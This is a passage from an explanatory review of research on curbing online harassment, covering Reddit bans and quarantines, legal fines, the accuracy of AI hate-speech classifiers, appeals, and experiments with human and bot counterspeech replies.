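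That is still worth having, and it is close to incapacitation. To find out whether people change, researchers have to leave the closed forum out of the comparison. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, did this for the roughly 2,000 forums that Reddit closed at once in June 2020. They identified 189,000 people who had commented in the larger of these forums and tracked their comments on the rest of Reddit.

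Outside the closed forums, these people used about 20% fewer slurs after the closure. The drop also appeared when Di Lizia and Shevchenko compared them with other users in the same discussions, so a move to politer discussions doesn't fully explain it. They were no more likely than other users to leave Reddit, and the most committed members commented about 5% more. The researchers found no sign that the old groups had re-formed elsewhere on Reddit.

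This is the best evidence that closing a forum changes behaviour, though a list of slurs misses insults in ordinary words, including most of Colin's. It is also only indirectly relevant to him. Closing a hateful forum deprives its members of an audience that rewards hostility, whereas Colin insults Ruth on a model-railway forum where most people presumably wish he would stop.

Reddit also has a milder measure called quarantine, which removes a forum from search results and warns visitors about offensive content but lets them in if they choose to continue. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied the quarantine of r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist forum, and r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. The number of new members fell by 79.5% on r/TheRedPill and 58% on r/The_Donald,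 but existing members used about as much misogynistic or racist language as before.

This suggests that warning people isn't always enough, since the members could hardly have missed the warning. But it was about the forum as a whole. It didn't identify which comments had broken a rule, and nobody lost an account.

### Where people go after a ban

A ban can push people to sites with weaker rules. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (Russo, Styzcen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that members of banned communities often move to more radical platforms, where their views may become more extreme, and that some of the hostility then returns to mainstream sites.

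Migration could cancel out the benefit of a ban. Suppose 100 people each post 10 insults a month. After a ban, 80 of them stay on the site and post 8 each, while 20 move to a harsher site and post 20 each. Monthly insults on the original site fall from 1,000 to 640, but the total across both sites rises to 1,040.

When harassers move to a new site, the effect on their targets depends on what they do there. Ruth may be better off if 20 people insult her somewhere she never visits, but she is worse off if they use the site to organise a pile-on or share her address, and the moderators of her own forum can do nothing about it.

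After a ban, some people turn to forums for leaving the movement. Russo and colleagues studied one such forum, r/exredpill, a Reddit forum for people who want to leave anti-feminist movements. After Reddit banned two of these movements' forums, in 2019 and 2021, activity in r/exredpill rose by 88% and 65%. The number of first-time posters there who had previously posted in one of the anti-feminist forums rose by 95% and 23%. The researchers found little evidence of such an increase after quarantines.

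The recovery forum did not become noticeably more toxic, so the newcomers didn't seem to be there to cause trouble. But joining it is only a possible first step, and the study did not measure whether they treated women better afterwards. Only about 12,700 people had ever posted in the recovery forum, compared with roughly 173,000 in the two banned forums.

The result weakens the objection that bans cut people off from anyone who might help. Losing the old forum may have led some members to look for a way out.

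### Fines for online comments

Legal action is slower and more severe than anything a website can do. Stahel and Weingartner (2024), in *Can Legal Sanctions Reduce Cyberviolence?*, interviewed four people in Switzerland who had to pay between $300 and $1,200 over offensive or defamatory Facebook comments they had written about women in public life. Two had settled out of court. All four said they now commented less and more carefully.

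The harassers had hardly thought about the consequences when they posted. One said he had considered them "not for a second". A heavier fine would probably not have stopped him the first time, because he wasn't thinking about fines. The cost became real to him only when he paid one.

The researchers also looked at the excuses people use to exempt themselves from a rule, such as that the target deserved it. Only one of the four had partly given these up. The others seem to have stopped harassing people without changing their minds, which would be evidence against the view that harassers must change their attitudes before they change their behaviour.

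Interviews with four people are weak evidence, however. The researchers invited about 70, and those who agreed to talk may have been the most remorseful. A victim support association supplied the names, which gave the interviewees a reason to sound reformed.

A government can also threaten platforms with fines, as Germany's NetzDG law does for networks that host hateful content. Grüning and Katsaros cite research linking the law to fewer hateful posts and hate crimes. The law works mainly by making companies enforce rules, so the research is little evidence of how an individual responds to a fine.

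### Does punishment make harassers worse?

Critics of punishment argue that it makes people resentful. People dislike losing a freedom, and some will break a rule just to show that they can. A harasser who thinks a sanction is unfair may blame the target for reporting him and take revenge. If loneliness or anger drove the harassment, a ban leaves the cause in place and may cut him off from some of the few people he talks to. On this view, Colin would come back angrier or find somebody else to insult.

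The averages show little sign of such a backlash. On Facebook, violations fell after deletions even among people who had broken the rules before. Yildirim and colleagues found no increase in hateful language in any of their comparisons. On Twitter, people made their tweet more offensive after less than 1% of prompts.

A minority of harassers could still react badly without this showing in the averages, and Colin might well be one of them. Most of these studies also followed accounts rather than people, so if Colin got a warning, abandoned his account and carried on under another name, the data would wrongly show that he had stopped.

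The argument about displacement is stronger, because some people do leave for other sites after a ban, but it applies mainly to bans. Someone who has a comment removed and gets a warning has much less reason to leave, and on Facebook such people were soon commenting about as much as before.

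## How well can AI enforce rules against harassment?

AI is useful for picking out posts that a human moderator should read. But in the largest independent audit, which covered hate speech on Twitter, it made too many mistakes to punish people on its own. There is much less public evidence about ordinary harassment like Colin's, or about the newest models.

### From a score to a penalty

Automated moderation usually works in four steps. A classifier scores how likely a post is to break a rule, and the platform compares the score with a threshold. If the score is higher, the platform acts, for example by hiding or deleting the post or suspending its author. The author can then appeal. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions. The Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* adds a middle option, in which the classifier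 sends a doubtful post to a person.

A large language model can replace the classifier. The platform gives the model the written rule and a post, and asks whether the post breaks the rule. Moderators can then change the rule by rewriting a paragraph, whereas an older classifier would need thousands of new examples.

Precision and recall measure how well either system works. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags. Raising the threshold for flagging usually improves precision and lowers recall, so fewer innocent people lose a post but more of Colin's insults reach Ruth.

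Meta may have made a trade like this in 2025, when it relaxed its hate speech rules and changed how it enforced the rest. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta's moderation mistakes fell by half, while bullying and harassment on Facebook increased. Because Meta changed the rules and enforcement together, these figures can't show how much each change contributed.

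### What Twitter left online

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) examines how often Twitter enforced its rule against hate speech. The researchers drew samples totalling 540,000 tweets from all 375 million public tweets posted in a 24-hour period in September 2022. The samples covered eight languages and four countries where most tweets were in English. Three trained native speakers read each sampled tweet and judged whether it was hate speech under Twitter's policy. Five months later, the researchers checked which tweets were still online.

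About 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and Twitter had suspended only 8.4% of the users who posted them. The 20% that had disappeared included tweets that users deleted themselves, so Twitter removed less than that. Hateful tweets were only 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral ones, a difference that could be due to chance. After adjusting for other features of the tweets and accounts, scams were 29 points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely.

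Twitter didn't seem to concentrate on the worst cases either. The 60 tweets in the sample that called for violence were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets, though with so few, the researchers could have missed a difference of 15 percentage points. Tweets that all three readers considered hateful disappeared about as often as those that only one reader did.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, about a month after people posted these tweets, and later renamed it X. Tonneau and colleagues attribute most of the results to the previous management, whose moderators stayed for roughly the first month. The figures don't show how X enforces its rules now, but they fit other evidence from the period, including leaked documents suggesting that Facebook removed about 5% of hateful content in 2021.

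Most of Colin's insults would not have counted as hateful in this audit. The readers classed abuse that doesn't target a protected group as "offensive" instead, and the hate speech policy allowed such abuse. The audit therefore doesn't show how well Twitter enforced its rules against harassing individuals.

### Why most flagged posts can be innocent

Tonneau and colleagues also tested whether software could have done better. They tried Perspective, GPT-5.1 (a language model OpenAI released in 2025), and the most popular free classifiers in each language. None was reliable enough to work alone. At any threshold, the classifiers either missed much of the hate or flagged large numbers of harmless tweets. GPT-5.1 caught a large share of the hate, but most of what it flagged was not hateful.

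The main reason is that hate speech is rare. On average across the eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, or 290 in every 100,000. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flags only 1% of the others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 261 | 29 | 290 |
| Not hateful | 997 | 98,713 | 99,710 |
| Total | 1,258 | 98,742 | 100,000 |

Only 261 of the 1,258 flagged posts, or about 21%, are hateful. The classifier correctly leaves 99% of harmless posts unflagged, but there are so many harmless posts that the ones it wrongly flags outnumber the hateful posts it catches.

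This invented classifier is much better than the real ones. When Tonneau and colleagues ranked tweets by score, they had to go through the top 3.2% to find half of the hateful ones. In 100,000 tweets, that means flagging 3,200 to catch about 145, so less than 5% of the flagged tweets would be hateful.

Precision also depends on which posts the classifier checks. If forum members report 1,000 posts and 100 of them are hateful, the hypothetical classifier flags 90 of those and 9 of the other 900, so its precision rises to 91%. That is a good reason to start with reported posts, although harassers can report their targets too.

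### A ban needs more certainty than an offer of help

If each flagged post in the table came from a different person and a website banned them all, it would ban 997 people who had not posted something hateful and 261 who had, a ratio of nearly four to one.

Frequent users are especially at risk of being wrongly flagged. With a 1% chance of error per post, someone who writes 100 harmless posts has a 63% chance of at least one wrong flag (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Requiring three flags before a ban would reduce the risk of a wrongful ban to about 8%, but only if the errors were independent. In practice, a classifier that wrongly flags someone's dialect or sense of humour will probably do so again, so a three-strikes rule would give the least protection to the people it wrongly flags most often.

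If the website instead sent the 1,258 authors a private offer of help, 997 innocent people would get a puzzling and perhaps insulting message, but they would keep their accounts. If 12% of the real offenders accepted, as in the chatbot study by Foote and colleagues, about 31 of them would talk to someone, but the targets would be no safer in the meantime.

A moderator can work out how sure to be before acting. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged post really breaks the rule, *B* the good that the action does if it does, and *C* the harm if it doesn't. Acting is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means that

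*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If a wrongful ban does four times as much harm as a correct ban does good, the moderator should be at least 80% sure the ban is correct. If a mistaken offer of help does only a tenth as much harm as a correct one does good, being about 9% sure is enough. A moderator who is 21% sure would therefore be justified in offering help but not in banning.

A website may still have good reason not to send the offers. If talking to someone doesn't change how harassers behave, *B* is close to zero and even a small harm outweighs it. An offer that mentions loneliness or anger would also depend on another guess, about the person's state of mind, which the classifier hasn't measured.

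### Letting people decide what the software finds

The same classifiers are much more useful for ranking tweets. A moderator who reads tweets at random would find one hateful tweet in about 345, compared with about one in 22 among the 3.2% ranked most likely to be hateful.

Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which software ranks tweets and people decide which to remove. They assumed that a moderator reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day and that three moderators check each tweet, which works out to about 267 fully checked tweets per moderator per day.

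With the number of moderators the platform reported in 2023, the system would have cut people's exposure to hate by about a quarter, on average across six languages. English, French and German speakers would have seen substantially less hate, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese speakers would have noticed almost no difference.

Preventing 80% of exposure to hate in English would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue, while the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. In German, it would have cost about $21 million a year, compared with a maximum fine of €50 million under German law at the time. Covering all eight languages would have cost 7.9% of revenue. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate stays online mainly because of how platforms spend their money, not because it is impossible to find.

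The estimate is cautious in some ways, since many platforms use one reviewer per post. But it assumes that the reviewers recognise every hateful tweet they read and remove it soon after it is posted. The people who labelled the tweets for the audit often disagreed.

A bigger problem for someone like Ruth is that the simulation ranked tweets partly by exposure. It multiplied each tweet's hate score by log(1 + *e*), where *e* is the number of likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. A tweet with no reactions in that time scored zero and went to the bottom of the list, however hateful it was, and two-thirds of hateful tweets had none. This is a sensible way to protect the general public, but an insult aimed at Ruth can hurt her even if nobody else reads it. Reviewing 80% of all hateful tweets, popular or not, would have cost 16.6% of revenue. A system designed to detect harassment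 might do better to look for accounts that keep replying to the same person.

A small forum can avoid most of this. If members of the model-railway forum write 1,000 posts a day and the invented classifier checks them all, it will flag about 13. A volunteer can easily read those, so there is little reason to let software ban members.

### Do newer models do better?

Newer models may do better than GPT-5.1, which is no longer a leading model. Tonneau and colleagues tested it with a single set of instructions, one tweet at a time. It answered only yes or no, so they couldn't use it to rank tweets.

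Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes early tests of more advanced models. One system for detecting sexual solicitation caught more than twice as many violations as human reviewers and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal people's login details, all of which review teams had missed. A third led to an 80% drop in user reports of accounts impersonating famous people. Meta says it will switch to such models only where they consistently outperform its existing methods.

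These results are impressive, but none is about harassment or hate speech. Unlike a fake login page, an insult has to be judged by who says it to whom, because the same words can be abuse between strangers and a joke between friends. The results also come from the company that wants to use the models. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta plans to rely less on the outside firms that supply its human reviewers.

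The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* quotes a Meta insider as saying that the company's new moderation models still remove or hide harmless posts, and that there is too little oversight for such a quick change. It also reports that Meta trains the models on past decisions by human reviewers. If so, the models may also learn the reviewers' mistakes.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. This is far better than the 21% in the example, but the figures cover every kind of rule, including ones that are easier to apply, and they don't show how much harassment Meta missed. Meta also says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted, but 0.1% of 100 billion posts would be 100 million.

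A fault in an automated system can also cause more mistakes in a short time than a careless human moderator could. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug in late 2025 that briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals.

### Context, and targets who answer back

Suppose Colin stops calling Ruth an idiot and starts asking sneering questions under everything she posts. After three weeks, Ruth tells him to piss off. A classifier that checks one comment at a time would flag only Ruth's reply. If the forum suspended her automatically, it would help Colin drive her away.

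Targets can also get into trouble for describing what happened to them. If Ruth quotes one of Colin's messages to show the moderators what he is like, her post contains his words. Tonneau and colleagues found that classifiers often mistook tweets that quoted or mentioned hate for hateful ones. They cite one earlier study in which this kind of mistake led to counterspeech being censored, and another in which both people and machines silenced users who shared their experiences of racism.

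Reclaimed slurs cause a similar problem. Some gay people, for instance, use a word for themselves that would be abusive from a stranger. To tell the difference, a moderator has to know who is speaking and to whom, which the text may not show. The human readers in the Twitter audit also saw only the text, so some of their judgements might have changed if they had seen the whole conversation.

Other harassing posts look harmless. CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that campaigns against online antisemitism, describes an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the caption "6 million" and a picture of a juice box. The picture stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A list of banned words would miss this reference. A language model might recognise it, but people who want to avoid detection can invent another.

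The quality of moderation also varies by language. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks hateful posts above other posts. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores close to the share of posts that are hateful. In the Twitter audit, the best classifier scored 0.31 for French, 0.11 for English and 0.02 for Turkish.

York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay—Accountability Must Keep Pace*, cite leaked documents about a Meta system for detecting terrorist content that "incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time". This presumably means that 77% of the Arabic posts it deleted were non-violent, since it is very unlikely to have deleted most of the Arabic posts on Facebook. They also describe research by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which found that training data for languages such as Kiswahili contained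 errors and bias, partly because companies had hired too few speakers of those languages.

### What an appeal can fix

An appeal lets the author supply missing context. Ruth could explain that she was quoting Colin, and a person who read the whole thread would probably restore her post.

But appeals correct only the mistakes that people challenge. If a fifth of the 997 wrongly flagged authors in the example appealed, and reviewers got 90% of those cases right, about 180 posts would go back up and more than 800 would stay down. Appeals by authors do nothing about the 29 hateful posts that the classifier missed, so targets also need a way to challenge decisions to leave posts up.

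Meta says that people make the final decision on appeals against the loss of an account, but many users doubt this. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* reports that the Oversight Board received more than 750 comments when it reviewed Meta's bans in 2026. Many commenters said they had been unable to appeal or had never learned why they lost their account, and many thought no human had looked at their case. People with a grievance are more likely to write in, so the comments don't show how common the problem is, but a company could easily address this doubt by telling users who or what made each decision.

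The case behind that review shows how slow enforcement can fail both the target and the harasser. Meta had permanently banned an Instagram user who threatened a journalist. In *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*, the Oversight Board agreed with the ban but criticised Meta for not promptly reviewing two clear and credible threats. The delay left the journalist in danger. In the Board's view, it also deprived the harasser of opportunities to correct his behaviour, because earlier penalties might have warned him in time. The Facebook evidence on deletions and warnings makes this plausible, but nobody can know whether earlier penalties would have changed this man's behaviour.

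The Board also wants Meta to give users a page showing their violations, penalties and appeals, and to tell them when AI has played a part in a decision, according to LatestLY's *Meta Oversight Board criticises opaque account suspension process*.

### Does fair treatment make people follow the rules?

Procedural fairness means the process is fair, whatever the result. The person learns which rule they broke, gets a chance to reply, and can expect the same treatment as anyone else. One theory, developed largely in research on courts and policing, is that people who consider the process fair are more willing to obey the rules later, even if the decision goes against them.

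Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues apply a similar idea to platforms in *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*. They argue that users feel powerless when a huge company penalises them without explanation, and that this breeds resentment. As members of the Integrity Institute, a group of people who work on platform safety, they may well have seen this happen, but they don't test how people behave after being penalised.

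The best evidence that fairness helps is still indirect. The Reddit users who behaved better after an explanation may have been easier to persuade anyway, since moderators may try harder to explain things to people who seem willing to listen. The polite warnings on Twitter and the deletions on Facebook don't settle whether fairness helps either.

A platform could fairly easily test whether explaining a removal or offering an appeal reduces later harassment. After removing posts, it could randomly send some posters a bare notice, some an explanation, and some an explanation with a quick appeal to a person. It would then count later violations in each group and ask the targets whether the harassment had stopped.

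Language models make such explanations much easier to write. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* describes researcher Willner's suggestion that models could explain both rules and decisions to users. But a model can produce a convincing explanation for a wrong decision. If the forum removed Ruth's post for quoting Colin and then sent her a long, polite explanation about respect, she would probably be angrier than if it had sent nothing.

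### Disagreement about how far to automate

York and McSherry work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American group that campaigns for civil liberties online. In July 2026 they argued that automation should help human moderators, not replace them. They want companies to disclose when they use automation, check it regularly for bias, and have people decide appeals promptly. They also endorse the Santa Clara Principles, under which companies should automate removals and suspensions only when they have high confidence in the results. By that standard, none of the systems in the Twitter audit should remove hate speech on its own.

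The EFF accepts that automation has benefits. Its earlier post, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), notes that automation can spare poorly paid moderators from looking at horrific material all day, though the people who label examples to train the software may have to look at it instead.

In October 2026, the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asked the public how platforms should use language models. Its questions included how the models compare with older systems, when they should pass a case to a person, and how outsiders could test them. The Board's leaders had already cautiously welcomed Meta's plans. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues hoped for fewer wrongful removals and better explanations, but warned that AI still has difficulty with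 sarcasm and coded language. They asked Meta to publish its test results and accept independent oversight.

In its reply to the consultation, CyberWell also sees a role for people in complex cases, but it worries more about what platforms miss. It wants models to recognise hate in comments, usernames and audio as well as in ordinary posts. It complains that platforms enforce their rules inconsistently against accounts with large followings that repeatedly spread hate.

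The sharpest disagreement is over the law. Tonneau and colleagues want governments to enforce existing fines, because platforms otherwise have too little reason to pay for moderators. The EFF opposes laws that require automated moderation, explicitly or in effect. Both concerns are reasonable. If a platform is fined for missing hate speech but not for deleting harmless posts, its cheapest response is to lower the threshold for automated removal, which deletes more of both.

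The threat of fines may also achieve little. Germany was the only place in the Twitter audit with a law in force that required platforms to remove such content, yet hateful tweets in German were no more likely to disappear than those in other languages. The samples were too small to rule out a difference of less than about 18 percentage points. The fines Germany imposed were for poor reporting and other procedural failures, so Twitter may have had little reason to fear one for leaving the tweets up.

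## Do replies from bystanders calm harassers online?

Replies from bystanders sometimes calm online harassers, but the effects are small and researchers have had trouble replicating them. Replies that ask people to think about how the target feels have slightly increased the number who delete a hateful post. The evidence that replies change what people post later is weaker. Replies written by an AI system worked no better than stock messages and may have worked worse.

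If another member tells Colin to leave Ruth alone, he might delete the insult or insult her less in future, or other members might stop liking his posts. A reply can achieve one of these without the others, so it matters which one a researcher measures. In these experiments, researchers tracked only the people who posted the abuse, so the results don't show whether a reply helps targets like Ruth.

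### A rebuke from a stranger

Several experiments follow one that the political scientist Kevin Munger ran on Twitter in 2015. Munger found 242 white men who had tweeted a racist slur at another user and who regularly used offensive language. About 50 got no reply. The others got a reply within a day from an account Munger controlled, which reminded them that such language hurts real people.

Each account's name and cartoon picture suggested either a white man or a black man, and the account had either about 500 followers or almost none. Only the white account with many followers significantly reduced use of the slur. In the following week, the men it had rebuked used the slur 0.26 fewer times a day than the control group, or about two fewer times over the week. Over a month the difference was 0.11 a day, and after two months Munger found no significant effect.

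Munger had expected the replies to work best on men who showed their real name or face, but slur use fell only among the most anonymous men. Among the 84 who gave a name or photo, slur use rose after a rebuke from the black account with few followers. Those 84 men were spread over five groups, so a few of them could have produced the rise.

If the main result is right, the effect of a rebuke depends heavily on who gives it. The same words might work on Colin coming from a popular member but not from a newcomer.

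### Asking people to imagine how it feels

In 2021, Dominik Hangartner and colleagues published an experiment on 1,350 Twitter users who had posted xenophobic messages. Users received either an appeal to empathy, a warning about the consequences of such posts, a joke, or no reply. The appeal to empathy increased deletions of the original message by 0.2 standard deviations and reduced xenophobic posts over the next four weeks by 0.1 standard deviations. Jokes and warnings had no consistent effect.

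The team's own summary, the Immigration Policy Lab's *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech*, reports a reduction in later posts of about a third. This figure and the 0.1 standard deviations can describe the same result. For example, if people post 3 such messages on average, with a standard deviation of 10, one message fewer is a third of the average and a tenth of a standard deviation.

Some of the same researchers then compared different appeals to empathy in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025). They studied 2,102 Twitter users who had posted xenophobic tweets in the winter of 2021–22. People running accounts under invented names replied within a day. Some asked the sender to imagine being, say, an Asian American reading the tweet. Others asked the sender to remember the last time someone attacked them on Twitter,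 and said that the people they had insulted must feel the same. Others mentioned an Asian-American friend who had received similar tweets and found them hurtful. A separate group got a reply that only expressed disapproval, and a control group got no reply.

In the control group, 5.1% of users deleted their tweet, compared with 6.6% after disapproval and 8.7% after an appeal to empathy. The appeal to empathy produced about 36 extra deletions per 1,000 people, and this effect remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Reminding people of a time they were attacked themselves seemed to work slightly better than the other appeals, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

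The appeals did not clearly change later behaviour. Over the next four weeks, xenophobic tweets made up 0.3% of posts by people who received an appeal and 0.6% of posts by the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The appeals may also have affected the audience. Tweets that received an appeal averaged 0.9 likes, compared with 2.0 in the control group. Gennaro and colleagues counted deleted tweets as having no likes, which lowered the average, but 36 extra deletions per 1,000 could not have halved it unless those tweets were unusually popular. More seriously, the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. If the effect is real, it matters for someone like Colin, who may be posting to get laughs.

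The senders wrote 418 replies to these messages. They apologised in 13, and in 180 they repeated the hateful message or attacked the account that had written to them. The rest were neutral. Anyone who defends Ruth is therefore much more likely to get abuse than an apology, which is one argument for having a bot reply instead.

### The same approach against sexist abuse

Munger's experiment also inspired the study by Whiley, Walasek and Juanchich, *Contributions to reducing online gender harassment*. They searched Twitter for two sexist phrases, checked by hand that the tweets were attacks on women, and randomly divided 847 of the users who had posted them into three groups. One group got a message saying that most people found some of their tweets about women unacceptable. Another was told that their tweets hurt women and asked to think about how women feel. The third got no message.

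Among the 666 users who tweeted often enough to analyse, neither message made a significant difference after 7 or 31 days to how often people used sexist slurs, how many people used them, or how negative their tweets were. Two users wrote back, both to mock the sender.

Whiley and colleagues suggest that people see sexist abuse as more normal than racist abuse, so a rebuke embarrasses them less. They also think a single tweet may be too weak, and that harassers may have dismissed it because it came from a woman, "Lizzy", whose account had only about 50 followers. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't test them.

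The delay may also have mattered, because a rebuke, like a penalty, may work better when the person remembers what it is for. Checking the tweets took so long that only 847 of the selected users were still active by the end. The messages then referred vaguely to "some of your tweets", whereas Munger's replies were to a particular tweet and came within a day.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest benefit, though it is good evidence against a large effect on sexist abuse. With about 215 people in each group, it could reliably detect an effect of 0.27 standard deviations, by the 16/*d*² rule. Hangartner's appeal to empathy reduced later xenophobic posts by only 0.1 standard deviations, and detecting that would take about 1,600 people in each group.

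### Objections that people make on their own

Other researchers have studied replies that ordinary users chose to write. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit* (Lee, 2024) describes a University of Southern California study of 25 hateful forums that Reddit has since banned. The researchers looked at newcomers, who they thought would be easier to influence than established members. Polite objections made little difference, but hostile ones made newcomers about 10% more likely to leave the forum.

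The researchers still advise against hostility, warning that it can start flame wars and may push people towards more extreme sites where nobody objects.

*Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024), a larger analysis, covers 16,513 newcomers to 104 hateful forums on Reddit. Newcomers who used hate speech were less likely to keep posting in the forum if someone objected. Toxic and non-toxic objections had the same effect on this, but toxic ones increased the chance of further hostility in the same discussion. This suggests that a bystander who insults Colin back is no more likely to make him leave than one who objects without insults, and may prolong the row.

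Nobody assigned these replies at random, so they may not have caused the departures. A newcomer who is only half committed to the forum's views might express them clumsily, attract objections and lose interest anyway. People who leave a forum may also continue the same behavior elsewhere.

*Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* examines more than 130,000 German political discussions on Twitter over four years, starting at the height of the migrant crisis in 2015. The least hate followed when people stated a plain opinion without insulting anyone, even if they offered no facts. Sarcasm also helped in some cases, especially against organised extremist groups. The researchers compared similar discussions, but the people in the calmer ones may have differed in unmeasured ways.

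This advice would be easy to follow. A member would be doing something similar if they ignored Colin and told Ruth what they thought of her new signal box.

### A bot in two Reddit forums

A bot can answer far more insults than volunteers can, and it isn't hurt by abuse in return. Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence against hate*, tested one for about six months in two Reddit forums, r/MensRights and r/TooAfraidToAsk. When software detected a personal attack, the bot waited three to six minutes and then replied with a message assembled from prewritten parts. Some messages expressed disapproval of the language, while others appealed to general values such as respect or reminded the attacker that there was a real person on the other side of the screen.

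The bot posed as a male Reddit user. The researchers had bought an account with an existing history, and one of them used it to post unrelated comments, such as some about the habits of octopuses. Whether a bot should hide that it is a bot is an ethical question, separate from whether it works.

The table shows what share of people's comments were personal attacks in the 60 days before and after the reply. Users in the comparison group came from other forums and got no reply.

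| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Appeal to general values | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Empathy | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| No reply | 1.9% | 2.0% |

These are drops of a fifth to a third, and they lasted much longer than the follow-up period in most of the other experiments. The three kinds of message worked about equally well.

The study's design makes it hard to know whether the bot was responsible for the improvement. Bilewicz and colleagues compared 454 users of the two forums with 437 users of other forums, so something else that happened in those two forums could explain the result. They found that attacks fell in r/MensRights compared with forums on similar topics, which makes a coincidence less likely. But the bot always stepped in just after an attack, while the researchers picked a random moment for each person in the comparison group. More people in the bot's group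 may therefore have been going through an unusually aggressive period that was about to end anyway.

The researchers also excluded anyone who posted fewer comments after the bot's reply than before it, whether they had calmed down or left angry. Finally, several of the researchers worked for Samurai Labs, the company that owned the detection software.

### The large trial on Reddit

Hemphill and colleagues avoided the main weakness of that study by assigning people at random. Between November 2019 and April 2020, their system identified 26,298 Reddit users who had posted a personal insult. It assigned 2,955 of them to get one of the 35 prewritten replies and the rest to get no reply.

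The replies followed seven strategies. The bot might apologise for the tense situation, express appreciation, urge people to abandon the thread, suggest a compromise, tell people to stop fighting, post a humorous picture, or offer sympathy ("Hey man, do you need a hug?"). A typical message of appreciation was "We appreciate your opinions, but not your aggressive language".

In the abstract, the researchers conclude that automated replies can reduce the rate of insults and that appreciation worked best, but their tables support a much narrower claim. People who got a reply were about as likely as the control group, who got none, to insult someone again in the following week (odds ratio 1.013). Before statistical adjustment, the control group averaged 1.14 insults that week, and the averages for the seven reply strategies were all slightly higher, ranging from 1.17 to 1.28.

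The claim that the bot helped comes from a separate analysis of how many insults people posted, which covers 9,229 users. It includes the share of each person's comments in the previous month that were insults. The table of results labels the figures odds ratios, but in a model of counts they multiply the expected number of insults. For appreciation, the multiplier is

1.318 × 0.949^*p*

where *p* is the earlier share of insults, in per cent. Someone with no earlier insults would post about 32% more after a message of appreciation. Each percentage point of earlier insults then cuts the expected number by about 5%. The two effects cancel out where 1.318 × 0.949^*p* = 1, which gives

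*p* = ln(1.318) / −ln(0.949) ≈ 5.3

These are the predictions for people with different histories:

| Earlier comments that were insults | Later insults, compared with no reply |
|---|---|
| 1% | 25% more |
| 3% | 13% more |
| 5.3% | No difference |
| 10% | 22% fewer |
| 20% | 54% fewer |

For all seven strategies together, replies go from harmful to helpful when about 4.7% of a user's comments are attacks. That rate is high compared with the average of only about 2% among the attackers that Bilewicz and colleagues studied, though the two teams used different software to detect attacks. The model predicts that appreciation would help with Colin if 10 of his last 100 comments were insults, but that the same message would make a milder offender worse.

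### How far to trust the result for appreciation

The prediction for Colin is less certain than the table suggests, because the analysis of counts left out people who did not insult anyone again, which undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. Suppose that, without a reply, 40 of every 100 users insult someone again and post 3 insults each, or 120 in total. If replies provoke 10 milder users into posting one insult each as well, the total rises to 130, but the average among those who reoffend falls from 3 to 2.6, so replies look helpful.

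Something similar may have happened with appreciation. Among people with no earlier insults, it raised the odds of any further insult by 27%, although the evidence was weak.

The results also depend on the outcome measured. Hemphill and colleagues measured both the number of insults and the share of people's comments that were insults. Across all strategies, the share was slightly higher among frequent insulters who got a reply. For someone who started at 10%, the model predicts a share of about 3.2% in the following week with a reply and 2.9% without one. Appreciation did better than most strategies, lowering both the number and the share among frequent insulters.

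Other strategies looked good on one measure and bad on the other. Among people who had posted few insults, suggesting a compromise reduced the number of later insults by about 12%, but among frequent insulters it raised the share of insults. The researchers advise moderators not to suggest compromises. Offering sympathy lowered the share among frequent insulters but was associated with about a third more insults in number, and the researchers describe it as promising.

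With seven strategies and three outcomes, some results will look impressive by chance. Only 269 people in the analysis got a message of appreciation. If about two in five of them insulted someone again, as in the whole sample, the estimate for the number of insults depends on roughly 100 people. The predicted benefit comes from the most abusive people in that group.

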